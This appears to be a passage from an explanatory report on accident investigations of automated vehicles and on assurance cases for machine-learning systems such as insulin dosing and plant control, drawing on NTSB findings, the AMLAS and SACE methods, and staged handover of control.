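On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's automated driving system used learned models to identify objects.

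A safety driver was supposed to correct the experimental software's mistakes, but nobody was reliably watching the road. The driver was watching a video on a phone, according to Fortune (2019), and less than five months earlier Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The Uber unit that tested the cars had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

Bus & Motorcoach News, citing the NTSB findings, reports that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, which it needed to predict her path. The car was travelling at roughly 20 metres per second, so it was about 110 metres away when it first detected her. With a half-second delay and firm braking, it could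 have stopped in about 43 metres.

To avoid braking for false alarms, Uber's engineers had also programmed the software to wait a second before responding to an emergency and limited how hard it could brake. They had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while the Uber system was driving. Each choice was easier to defend if an alert driver was ready to brake, so safety came to depend on one person's attention.

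NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Uber put a second person back in its cars, removed the one-second wait and allowed Volvo's braking to work alongside its own system. The law changed less than Uber's practices did. NTSB (2019) recommended, among other things, that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads. Until then, submission had been voluntary.

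### Two Ford crashes, 2024

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the most recent investigation of supervised driving, which covers two night-time crashes involving the Ford Mustang Mach-E. In San Antonio in February 2024, a car using Ford's BlueCruise system hit a stationary Honda at about 75 miles an hour and killed the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia eight days later, another hit two stationary cars at about 72 miles an hour and killed their drivers. In both crashes, neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or steered before the impact.

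BlueCruise is a level 2 system, so the driver must watch for hazards, and a camera checks where the driver is looking. Yet both drivers were relying on the car to notice obstacles that it was likely to miss. Ford designed the cruise control so that, above 65 miles an hour, it does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving, because signs and bridges can look like stopped cars and braking for them would endanger the traffic behind. Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect current emergency braking systems to detect obstacles with enough confidence to brake in such conditions. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but it didn't mention the 65-mile-an-hour limit.

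The driver therefore had to notice the hazard that the car would not respond to. Ford relied on the camera to keep the driver watching the road, but the system issued an alert only after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds. At 75 miles an hour, the car covers about 167 metres in that time. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly needs about 143 metres to stop. So a stationary car could come into view and become too close to avoid before the first alert.

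A brief look at the road also reset the timer, so a driver who repeatedly looked at a screen for four seconds and the road for half a second would never get an alert, despite looking away almost 90% of the time. In Philadelphia, where the driver was also impaired by alcohol, the problem was instead that the camera could not distinguish attention to the road from attention to a phone held in front of it.

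In both crashes, the vehicle ahead of the Ford swerved out of the way moments before the impact. This closely resembles the test-track experiment in which some supervising drivers hit an object revealed when another car changed lanes. The Ford crashes show that something similar can happen on public roads and kill people.

NTSB found that both drivers had relied too much on the automation. It also criticised Ford for letting drivers use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off, and for letting them set the speed-limiting version of cruise control up to 20 miles an hour above the speed limit. It asked Ford to change both and to make the camera count repeated short distractions. It asked NHTSA to set requirements for driver monitoring and for recording data on partial automation. NTSB can only make recommendations. NHTSA had separately issued a new federal braking standard that covers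 crashes like these.

### Driverless cars without a finished accident report

By 20 April 2026, NTSB had completed only two investigations of automated driving systems, according to its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*. One covered the Tempe crash, and the other covered a minor collision in Las Vegas in 2017, when a truck backed into a slow driverless shuttle. The shuttle had stopped as designed. NTSB listed as a contributing factor that the shuttle's attendant was not in a position to take manual control and move it out of the way. Both vehicles had someone aboard who was supposed to be able to intervene.

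The completed investigations of cars with nobody in the driver's seat come from NHTSA, which looks for defects across a fleet instead of explaining one crash. It opened one into Waymo in May 2024 after 22 reports of collisions and odd behaviour. NHTSA wrote in its opening document that the cars had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles. The agency closed the case in July 2025, citing two recalls in which Waymo updated its software (The Star, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, 2025). By then it had 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury (*Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*).

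A second problem has been harder to fix. Waymo's cars would stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then drive on before the lights went off, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have no driver to catch a fault in the software's rules for buses. Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025. But a year later NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, after finding that most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

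The incidents after the update cast doubt on the assumption that it had removed the fault. They show that it didn't prevent every case. They don't show that it had no effect, because Waymo's cars may have driven more miles near schools in the later period, and school districts may have watched them more closely.

NTSB is separately investigating two Waymo incidents from January 2026. In Austin, a Waymo was one of six vehicles that passed a stopped school bus, and nobody crashed (NTSB). In Santa Monica, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old, who reported minor injuries. NTSB had not determined a probable cause in either case when it last updated its list in April.

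### Medical advice and weather warnings

Bad medical advice rarely leads to an investigation like these. Few countries have a medical counterpart to the NTSB, and the evidence is often a patient's memory and an incomplete file. In 2025, Audrey Eichenberger and colleagues, doctors in Seattle, described a 60-year-old man who had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. Bromide poisoning made him paranoid, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

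Doctors who treated a man for bromide poisoning after he had consulted ChatGPT about replacing chloride in his diet never saw the conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, but they couldn't establish what the man had asked or whether he had ignored a warning. By contrast, when the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, investigated the 2002 mid-air collision at Überlingen, it knew what each pilot had said, to the second.

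Weather services review their warnings after disasters. After a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, reviewers from the US National Weather Service found that most of the residents they interviewed had not taken shelter at the first warning. Residents had looked for confirmation first, partly because they had heard sirens so often. The case involved no AI, and the warning was correct, but the assumption that people would act on it at once was wrong. Comparing forecasts with the weather could not have tested that assumption.

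### What a case can establish

A single case can disprove an assumption that is supposed to hold every time. If a manufacturer argues that any trained crew will correct a fault within seconds, one trained crew that couldn't refutes the argument. A case can also reveal a mechanism that nobody had thought to test, such as a quick glance at the road resetting an alert.

An accident investigation can't show how often the mechanism behind an accident operates. Ten fatal crashes involving inattentive drivers are consistent with drivers missing one hazard in 20 or one in 20 million, depending on how many hazards they handled safely, which accident reports don't record. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA had to assume a failure rate for crews to predict further crashes, because it couldn't derive one from that crash.

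Collecting more cases is not enough to establish whether automated vehicles crash more often than human drivers. NHTSA (2026) analysed 1,493 crashes of automated vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025 by type, location and movement, and warned that "no safety claims are being made". Comparing crash rates also requires mileage data and a human benchmark, as in the comparisons of Waymo's fleet with ordinary drivers.

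Investigators also choose their cases, usually favouring those that involve deaths, new technology or public concern. When a driverless train belonging to the mining company Rio Tinto ran into a stationary one and derailed 22 wagons, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau decided not to follow it up, though the rail regulator did (Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*). The number of published reports therefore depends on investigators' priorities as well as on the number of accidents.

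Investigators can disagree even when they have good recordings. The Ethiopian investigators' explanation of the second MAX crash focused on MCAS. Their American and French counterparts agreed that MCAS was central but objected that the report included too little about how the crew had flown the aircraft. Missing data make investigations harder. The NTSB found that Ford's cars did not record whether the speed-limiting cruise control was on, and that reporting differed so much between carmakers that NHTSA's crash data were probably incomplete.

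TRL, a British transport research organisation, has proposed a body to investigate automated vehicles that is independent of the police and the regulator. Investigators could then more easily ask why a safety driver had looked away, without first deciding whether to prosecute. Their investigations would explain individual accidents but still wouldn't measure how often accidents happen.

### Whether aids receive too little scrutiny

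Some safety experts suspect that a system faces weaker requirements once its developer or regulator has classed it as an aid to a person. The best evidence is the MAX, where the pilots' expected response lowered the standard for MCAS by a factor of 10,000. The Tempe crash also supports this suspicion. Weeks earlier, Arizona's governor had ordered companies to certify some safety features before testing cars with nobody aboard, but cars with a safety driver didn't need that certification. The NTSB also blamed several of the gaps in BlueCruise on the lack of federal guidance for partial automation. By contrast, two federal agencies investigated Waymo, a driverless service, over a bus incident in which nobody was hurt.

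The Überlingen collision is a less clear case. Engineers had tested the collision-avoidance equipment thoroughly, and it gave the Tupolev the correct instruction. The weakness was in the rules for using it alongside an air traffic controller, which more testing of the equipment alone wouldn't have exposed. The school bus incidents show that false assumptions can affect driverless cars too.

The cases are also a poor sample for judging aids in general. They became famous because the person failed, and only the collision-avoidance equipment was purely advisory; MCAS, Uber's software and BlueCruise all controlled actuators directly. The cases therefore offer little evidence about whether a program that marks X-rays needs more scrutiny than it gets.

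The investigations do support a narrower criticism, which is that the safety arguments in the MAX, Tempe and Ford cases relied on a person to catch errors when nobody had shown that people could do so under realistic conditions. Reliance on a person to catch errors is the last of the five boundary tests. Boeing had tested pilots' responses to unwanted stabiliser movement in a simulator, but NTSB found in 2019 that the simulation left out the sensor failure that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore never faced the other alarms that the Lion Air and Ethiopian crews had to deal with at the same time.

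## Assurance cases at each level of control

An assurance case states each claim beside its evidence, which makes it easier to find untested assumptions, such as those about the pilots and drivers in the accident cases. The case must change whenever the system gains more control, even if the learned model stays the same.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides an assurance case into claims, evidence and argument. A claim states a property of the system or its surroundings. Evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment that supports a claim. The argument breaks the top claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

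An engineer could set out Boeing's reasoning about MCAS, the function that pushed the 737 MAX's nose down, as an assurance case. The top claim would be that a false activation will not cause a crash. The supporting claims would be that false activations are rare, that the aircraft stays controllable and that pilots respond within seconds. The evidence for the claim about pilots would be simulator sessions with no other alarms. A reviewer who compared the two would have had good reason to ask for a better test.

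Many engineers draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols that Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. The diagram shows the claims and evidence, the strategy for dividing each claim, the context in which it applies and the assumptions behind it. In the MCAS example, one assumption would be that pilots have only one fault to deal with. If an assumption is false, the claims that depend on it are no longer supported.

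Small doubts can also add up. If a top claim depends on three smaller claims and confidence in each is 95%, confidence in the top claim can be as low as 85%.

For conventional software, Bloomfield and Rushby describe four checks. Engineers first ask whether the requirements would make the system safe, for example whether stopping insulin at a certain glucose level prevents dangerous lows. They then show that the specification meets the requirements and that the code matches the specification. Finally, they show that any code the requirements didn't call for, such as unused parts of a software library, does no harm. A learned model usually has no detailed specification to compare it with, so engineers can't complete this sequence.

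### AMLAS and SACE

The University of York's method for learned components, AMLAS, offers a substitute for the missing steps. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set it out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages:

1. **Scope:** decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component must meet.
2. **Requirements:** turn them into requirements that developers can test the model against.
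3. **Data:** specify, collect and check the data for training and testing.
4. **Learning:** train the model and justify the choices made along the way.
5. **Verification:** test the model on data that its developers did not use to build it.
6. **Deployment:** install the model in the system and test them together.

Each stage ends with a template argument that the developers fill in with their own evidence. A full case contains 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to emergency braking for pedestrians. Developers often have to go back a stage. For example, if the model fails in fog during verification, they may need more pictures of fog or a different requirement.

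In the second stage, developers turn a safety requirement into a number. In one of the guidance's examples, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians there in their correct positions. The model draws a box around each pedestrian, so the requirement becomes that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. Developers can test this, but they also have to justify the 10%. A box that cut off the pedestrian's legs could still meet this limit, so they need other requirements too.

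The first stage determines how much the model has to achieve. Hawkins and colleagues allow a lighter requirement where a conventional component can compensate for the model's errors. They also let developers take account of human checks on the output, such as the pharmacist's check of drug doses, provided developers allow for automation bias.

AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends it to models that learn by trial and reward, which suits control tasks. Paterson and colleagues say they focus mainly on models such as image classifiers, not large language models.

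AMLAS has a companion for the whole system, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, whose current version is by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026). The top claim is that the system is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life". The argument splits into two claims, one for the system inside its intended operating conditions and one for outside them.

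To support the first claim, developers describe the operating conditions in enough detail to find the hazards. For an office delivery robot, listing "doors" is too coarse because some sensors can't detect translucent ones. The developers then look for hazardous scenarios, each combining a situation, a state of the surroundings and a decision by the system. In one possible scenario for an insulin pump, the user is asleep, the sensor reads too high and the pump adds insulin, which would be the right decision if the reading were accurate.

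Developers next define how the system will stay safe in those scenarios, derive requirements, and check the design and any new failures it introduces. They use AMLAS for learned components and conventional methods for the rest. The claim about operation outside the intended conditions needs its own evidence that the system can recognise the boundary of those conditions and limit the risk beyond it.

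SACE has two important gaps. Its top claim covers the system's whole life, but the method covers only work done before the system enters service. Hawkins and colleagues also assume that somebody else has defined "sufficiently safe". A company could follow every stage correctly and still need a regulator to decide whether one severe injury per million hours is acceptable.

### Trust in the model or in a guard

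Developers who use AMLAS collect evidence about the learned model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to rely on the model as little as possible. They argue that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of any critical component, which isn't feasible for a learned model. They therefore think the safety claim should rest on a guard, a simpler component that overrides the model. They accept that real designs lie on a spectrum between trusting the model and trusting only the guard.

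The argument works best where a guard can detect the danger without learned perception. If a drone is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace, ordinary navigation equipment can locate it and an ordinary autopilot can turn it back. Safety then doesn't depend on how the learned controller behaves inside the block.

A self-driving car's guard has to locate other road users. Engineers could build the guard from radar and conventional emergency braking, which they can assure, but this guard would act late, brake hard and miss many dangers from the side. A guard with learned perception could act earlier and more smoothly, but its perception would also need assurance.

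Bloomfield and Rushby's compromise comes from nuclear power. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in when the plant nears the edge of its normal range, and a highly assured shutdown system stops it as a last resort. In a car, the middle layer could be a second learned system that looks only for danger. Suppose the main controller creates 1,000 dangerous situations a year across a fleet and the middle layer resolves 950. The emergency brake then acts 50 times instead of 1,000, which passengers may tolerate. But the safety claim still rests on the brake, because nobody can firmly establish that the middle layer will resolve that many.

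Winther and Fredriksen (2025) reach a similar conclusion about industrial plants in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*. If developers insist that the AI itself be safe, they may have to choose a less capable kind. If an independent system already protects the plant, a mistake by the AI stops production but doesn't injure anyone. However, this approach can require new infrastructure. In their driving example, cars could keep their lanes without AI by following a cable, but only if one were buried under the road.

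Which approach is better depends on what the guard can measure and what it can undo. An insulin pump's guard can read glucose from a sensor and stop delivery without any learned perception. But it can't remove insulin already delivered, which keeps working for hours, and a false sensor reading affects both the guard and the model. A pump's assurance case therefore needs evidence about both.

### One glucose model at four levels

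Suppose a company trains a model to predict a person's glucose 30 minutes ahead from sensor readings. It could use the same model to show a trend, suggest an insulin dose, dose automatically within fixed limits or dose without supervision. The table outlines the assurance case at each level for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin. The last column lists the safeguards that the argument can no longer rely on.

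| Use of the model | Top claim | Main hazards | Evidence needed | What falls away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a trend | The forecast is accurate enough for its stated use | False reassurance; old data that look current | Comparison with blood tests and later readings; tests of whether users understand the screen | Nothing, since the user makes every decision |
| Suggests a dose | Users have no more dangerous lows than people who work out their own doses | Wrong meal entry; approval of a wrong dose | Trials with users; planted wrong doses | The user's own calculation |
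| Doses within fixed limits | The limits prevent severe overdoses, and treatment stays safe when data are lost | False high readings; build-up of insulin; failed handover | Proof or thorough tests of the limits; closed-loop simulation; clinical trials | Approval of each automatic dose |
| Doses without supervision | Glucose stays acceptable through meals, exercise, illness and faults without help from the user | Meals detected late; insulin for a meal nobody ate; unnoticed faults | Long trials without user input; far more data on severe lows; tests of fault detection | Meal announcements and the user as a back-up |

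For a display, testing predictions against known outcomes may be nearly enough. Bloomfield and Rushby think that systems posing no immediate threat to life may need only modest confidence, which careful statistical testing could provide. The stated use still matters. In June 2026, the FDA cleared the first over-the-counter glucose monitor for children, but only for those who don't use insulin (FDA, 2026). A wrong reading might lead such a child to eat an unnecessary snack, but it could lead someone who injects insulin to take a dangerous dose.

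When the model suggests a dose, the risk depends only partly on the model's accuracy. Suppose a patient needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, and each unit lowers glucose by 40 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). If the patient enters a 60-gram meal as 75 grams, the program suggests 1.5 units too many. Glucose then ends up at 60 mg/dL instead of the intended 120, and anything below 70 counts as low. The calculation was correct, so a test of the software alone would find no fault. The company would need to watch people enter meals and see how often they approve a wrong dose.

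Automatic dosing within limits has the strongest published evidence. Most trials measure time in range, the share of the day a person's glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomised trials of Control-IQ, which adjusts insulin automatically but still needs the user to announce meals. Control-IQ raised time in range by 11.75 percentage points. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* reports a gain of 12.4 points, or about three more hours a day, in a 13-week trial with 102 children under six.

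These trials are good evidence that automatic dosing improves ordinary control, but much weaker evidence about rare disasters. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports that people using automated delivery in another large trial had 1.82 severe lows per 100 patient-years. The 68 young children who used Control-IQ for 13 weeks contributed only 17 patient-years. Even if none of them had a severe low, the rule of three would only rule out rates above about 18 per 100 patient-years, ten times the rate in the other trial. The review *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Children and Adolescents* likewise concludes that there were too few severe lows to determine the risk.

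The assurance case also has to cover the hours when automation is off. In one trial with 36 adults, the system was operational 90.2% of the time (*Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump*). Each person used it for 12 days, so they spent about 28 hours without automatic dosing. In a trial with 26 dialysis patients who had type 2 diabetes, the only severe episode of low blood sugar in the period assigned to automated dosing occurred while the algorithm wasn't running (*Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*). An analysis of only the hours of automatic dosing would have left out that episode.

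### How close insulin dosing is to working unsupervised

Some people use "fully closed-loop" for any system that works without meal announcements, while others reserve it for one that needs no user input at all (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026, *Fully closed-loop systems*). These definitions lead to different top claims in an assurance case, because a person whose pump handles meals may still have to prepare it for exercise, respond to illness and replace a failed sensor.

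The longest trial without meal announcements, CLOSE-IT, used software that patients and their families had developed as an open-source project. All participants first used the system with announcements for 12 weeks. Half then stopped announcing meals for another 12 weeks. Their time in range was 66%, compared with 69% for the others. The adjusted difference was 2.2 points, with a confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 1.7 points better. The worse end of that interval is about an hour and a half less in range per day, which met the standard the researchers had set. The results are preliminary, and the trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets.

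Meals are difficult because the pump detects them late. Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, tested a neural network that detects meals from glucose readings and doses for them. It detected 83.3% of meals, on average 26 minutes after they began, and 16.6% of its detections were false. Giving insulin for a meal that was not eaten would be more dangerous than missing a meal, so each dose has to be limited in case the detection is wrong.

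A learned controller is easier to assure if it copies one that engineers already understand. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a small neural network that Pryor and colleagues trained to imitate an existing dosing algorithm. On past data, 99% of the network's small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's, and none differed when glucose was below 70. The pump's manufacturer would still have to examine the remaining 1%, which is about three doses a day if the pump sends a command every five minutes. Six adults then used the network for a week, which is enough to show that it works but not that it is safe.

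In January 2026, Lal and colleagues wrote that no commercial system was cleared for use without meal announcements. In October, Isaacs (2026) reported in *Diabetes Dialogue* that automated systems still relied on users to announce meals and exercise, and that experts had agreed on a new definition of what a fully closed-loop system must achieve. Bellini (2026), also in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes a first trial of an algorithm with optional announcements in 24 adults, and *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* describes a planned 26-week trial with 244 adults who have type 2 diabetes. The published trials support a claim about skipping meal announcements, but nobody has yet shown that people with type 1 diabetes can safely leave a pump unsupervised.

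### Moving up and moving back

A company can give a system authority in stages, from a display to automatic dosing, and collect at each stage some of the evidence required for the next. The criteria in this table are examples for an industrial plant, whose owners would set the actual numbers in advance.

| Stage | What the system does | Reason to move up | Reason to move back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Calculates actions that nobody carries out | Three months without an action that would have broken a limit | Unreliable input data |
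| Advice | Recommends actions to operators | Operators independently check a sample and find no unsafe advice | An unsafe recommendation |
| Supervised action | Acts while operators watch | Every planned switch back to the old controller works | More interventions than agreed |
| Independent action | Acts without constant supervision | | New equipment, a major update or conditions outside the tests |

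Silent running costs little and harms nobody, but like a test on recorded driving, it never exposes the new system to the results of its own errors. When the system gives advice, operators may accept 99% of its recommendations because the advice is excellent or because they have stopped checking it, so the table requires an independent check of a sample instead of a high acceptance rate.

Before the system acts autonomously, its owners need a fallback. Winther and Fredriksen suggest keeping the existing controller for this purpose and using a monitor to switch between it and the AI, much as in the Simplex design. If the plant has no separate safety system, the owners also have to show that neither the AI nor the monitor can stop the existing controller from working.

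Staged use can also reduce the amount of testing before launch. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers have strong reasons to think a conventional system contains no dangerous faults, a failure-free test can support confidence in about ten times as many hours of use as the test lasted. A maker that expects 100,000 hours of use in the first year would then need 10,000 hours of testing. A first year without failures would support a claim about the next million hours. They warn that this tenfold gain may not apply to learned models, because it depends on an understanding of the system that engineers lack for such models.

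Google first used AI to advise the operators of its data centres' cooling systems, and later to control those systems. In 2016, Richard Evans and Jim Gao reported that neural networks had recommended settings for the pumps, chillers and cooling towers at a live data centre. Engineers switched the recommendations on and off to measure their effect, and found that following them cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. But operators had to review and apply the recommendations themselves, which took a lot of effort.

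In 2018, Chris Gamble and Jim Gao described a version that controlled the plant directly. Every five minutes, it collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose those that would save the most energy within safety limits. It discarded actions whose predicted effects were too uncertain. The software checked each remaining action against limits that the operators had set, and the data centre's own control system checked it again before carrying it out. Operators could take back control at any time, and if the AI failed, the plant returned to its conventional rules.

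Savings from direct control rose from 12% to about 30% within months. The 40% saving from advice in 2016 came from a different site and comparison, so the lower figures don't show that control worked worse. Google had also narrowed the range of permitted actions, giving up some savings for safety. The example is good evidence that transferring control in stages is practical. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the reported savings are in energy and an overheated data centre mainly endangers computers.

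In early 2022, the engineering company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement-learning system control part of a distillation process at JSR's chemical plant in Japan for 35 days. Conventional automatic controllers hadn't been able to manage that part, so experienced operators had set the valves by hand. The plant adopted the system permanently in 2023, and its new owner, ENEOS Materials, reported about 40% less steam use than under manual control. The plant's fallback is manual control, which will become less dependable if the operators stop practising.

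A system can return to an earlier stage of control without having failed. Lal and colleagues explain that some users of open-source insulin systems announce one meal and leave the next to the software, depending on what they are eating and how much attention they can spare. A plant can likewise return to supervised action during maintenance or a heatwave. An assurance case for such a system has to cover every stage in use and the changes between them.

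### The case against assurance cases

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to enter service, so they may look for evidence that supports their claim and overlook evidence against it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism in 2011 and argued that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this confirmation bias among the standing objections to assurance cases, along with poor guidance on building a good argument and difficulty expressing uncertainty.

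The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft with no AI. The safety case had recently been completed when a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. The people preparing it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. The contractor, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

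Independent review is one answer because it removes one reason to be lenient, but reviewers also need time, expertise and the power to withhold approval. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had approved the work without properly checking it.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend including counter-arguments in the case. Reviewers try to defeat each claim, and the case's writers must answer with evidence or change the claim. Suppose an insulin pump maker claims that a false high glucose reading will not cause an overdose, because its sensor is accurate. A reviewer could object that paracetamol makes some glucose sensors read too high. The maker might test its sensor with the drug, warn users or limit how much insulin the pump can add after a sudden rise. The objection and the answer both stay in the case, so a later engineer who chooses a different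 sensor knows what to test again. This method addresses confirmation bias, though it depends on somebody thinking of the objection.

Operating a system can expose assumptions that nobody questioned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring for inputs unlike those a system was developed for, because the system's surroundings will change during its life. *ACCESS* (2024) similarly proposes moving some assurance work from development into operation and keeping the assurance case up to date. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) go further in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a proposal for the US Department of Defense under which a system counts as assured only while its owners keep up the checks that the case requires.

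Such checks need to test specific claims. If a pump's case depends on users replacing their sensors every ten days, the maker can check the pumps' records for older sensors. If it finds many, it has to show that the readings are still accurate or make the pump stop automatic dosing when a sensor expires. It can do this before anyone has a severe low, whereas a maker that only counted injuries would have to wait for them.
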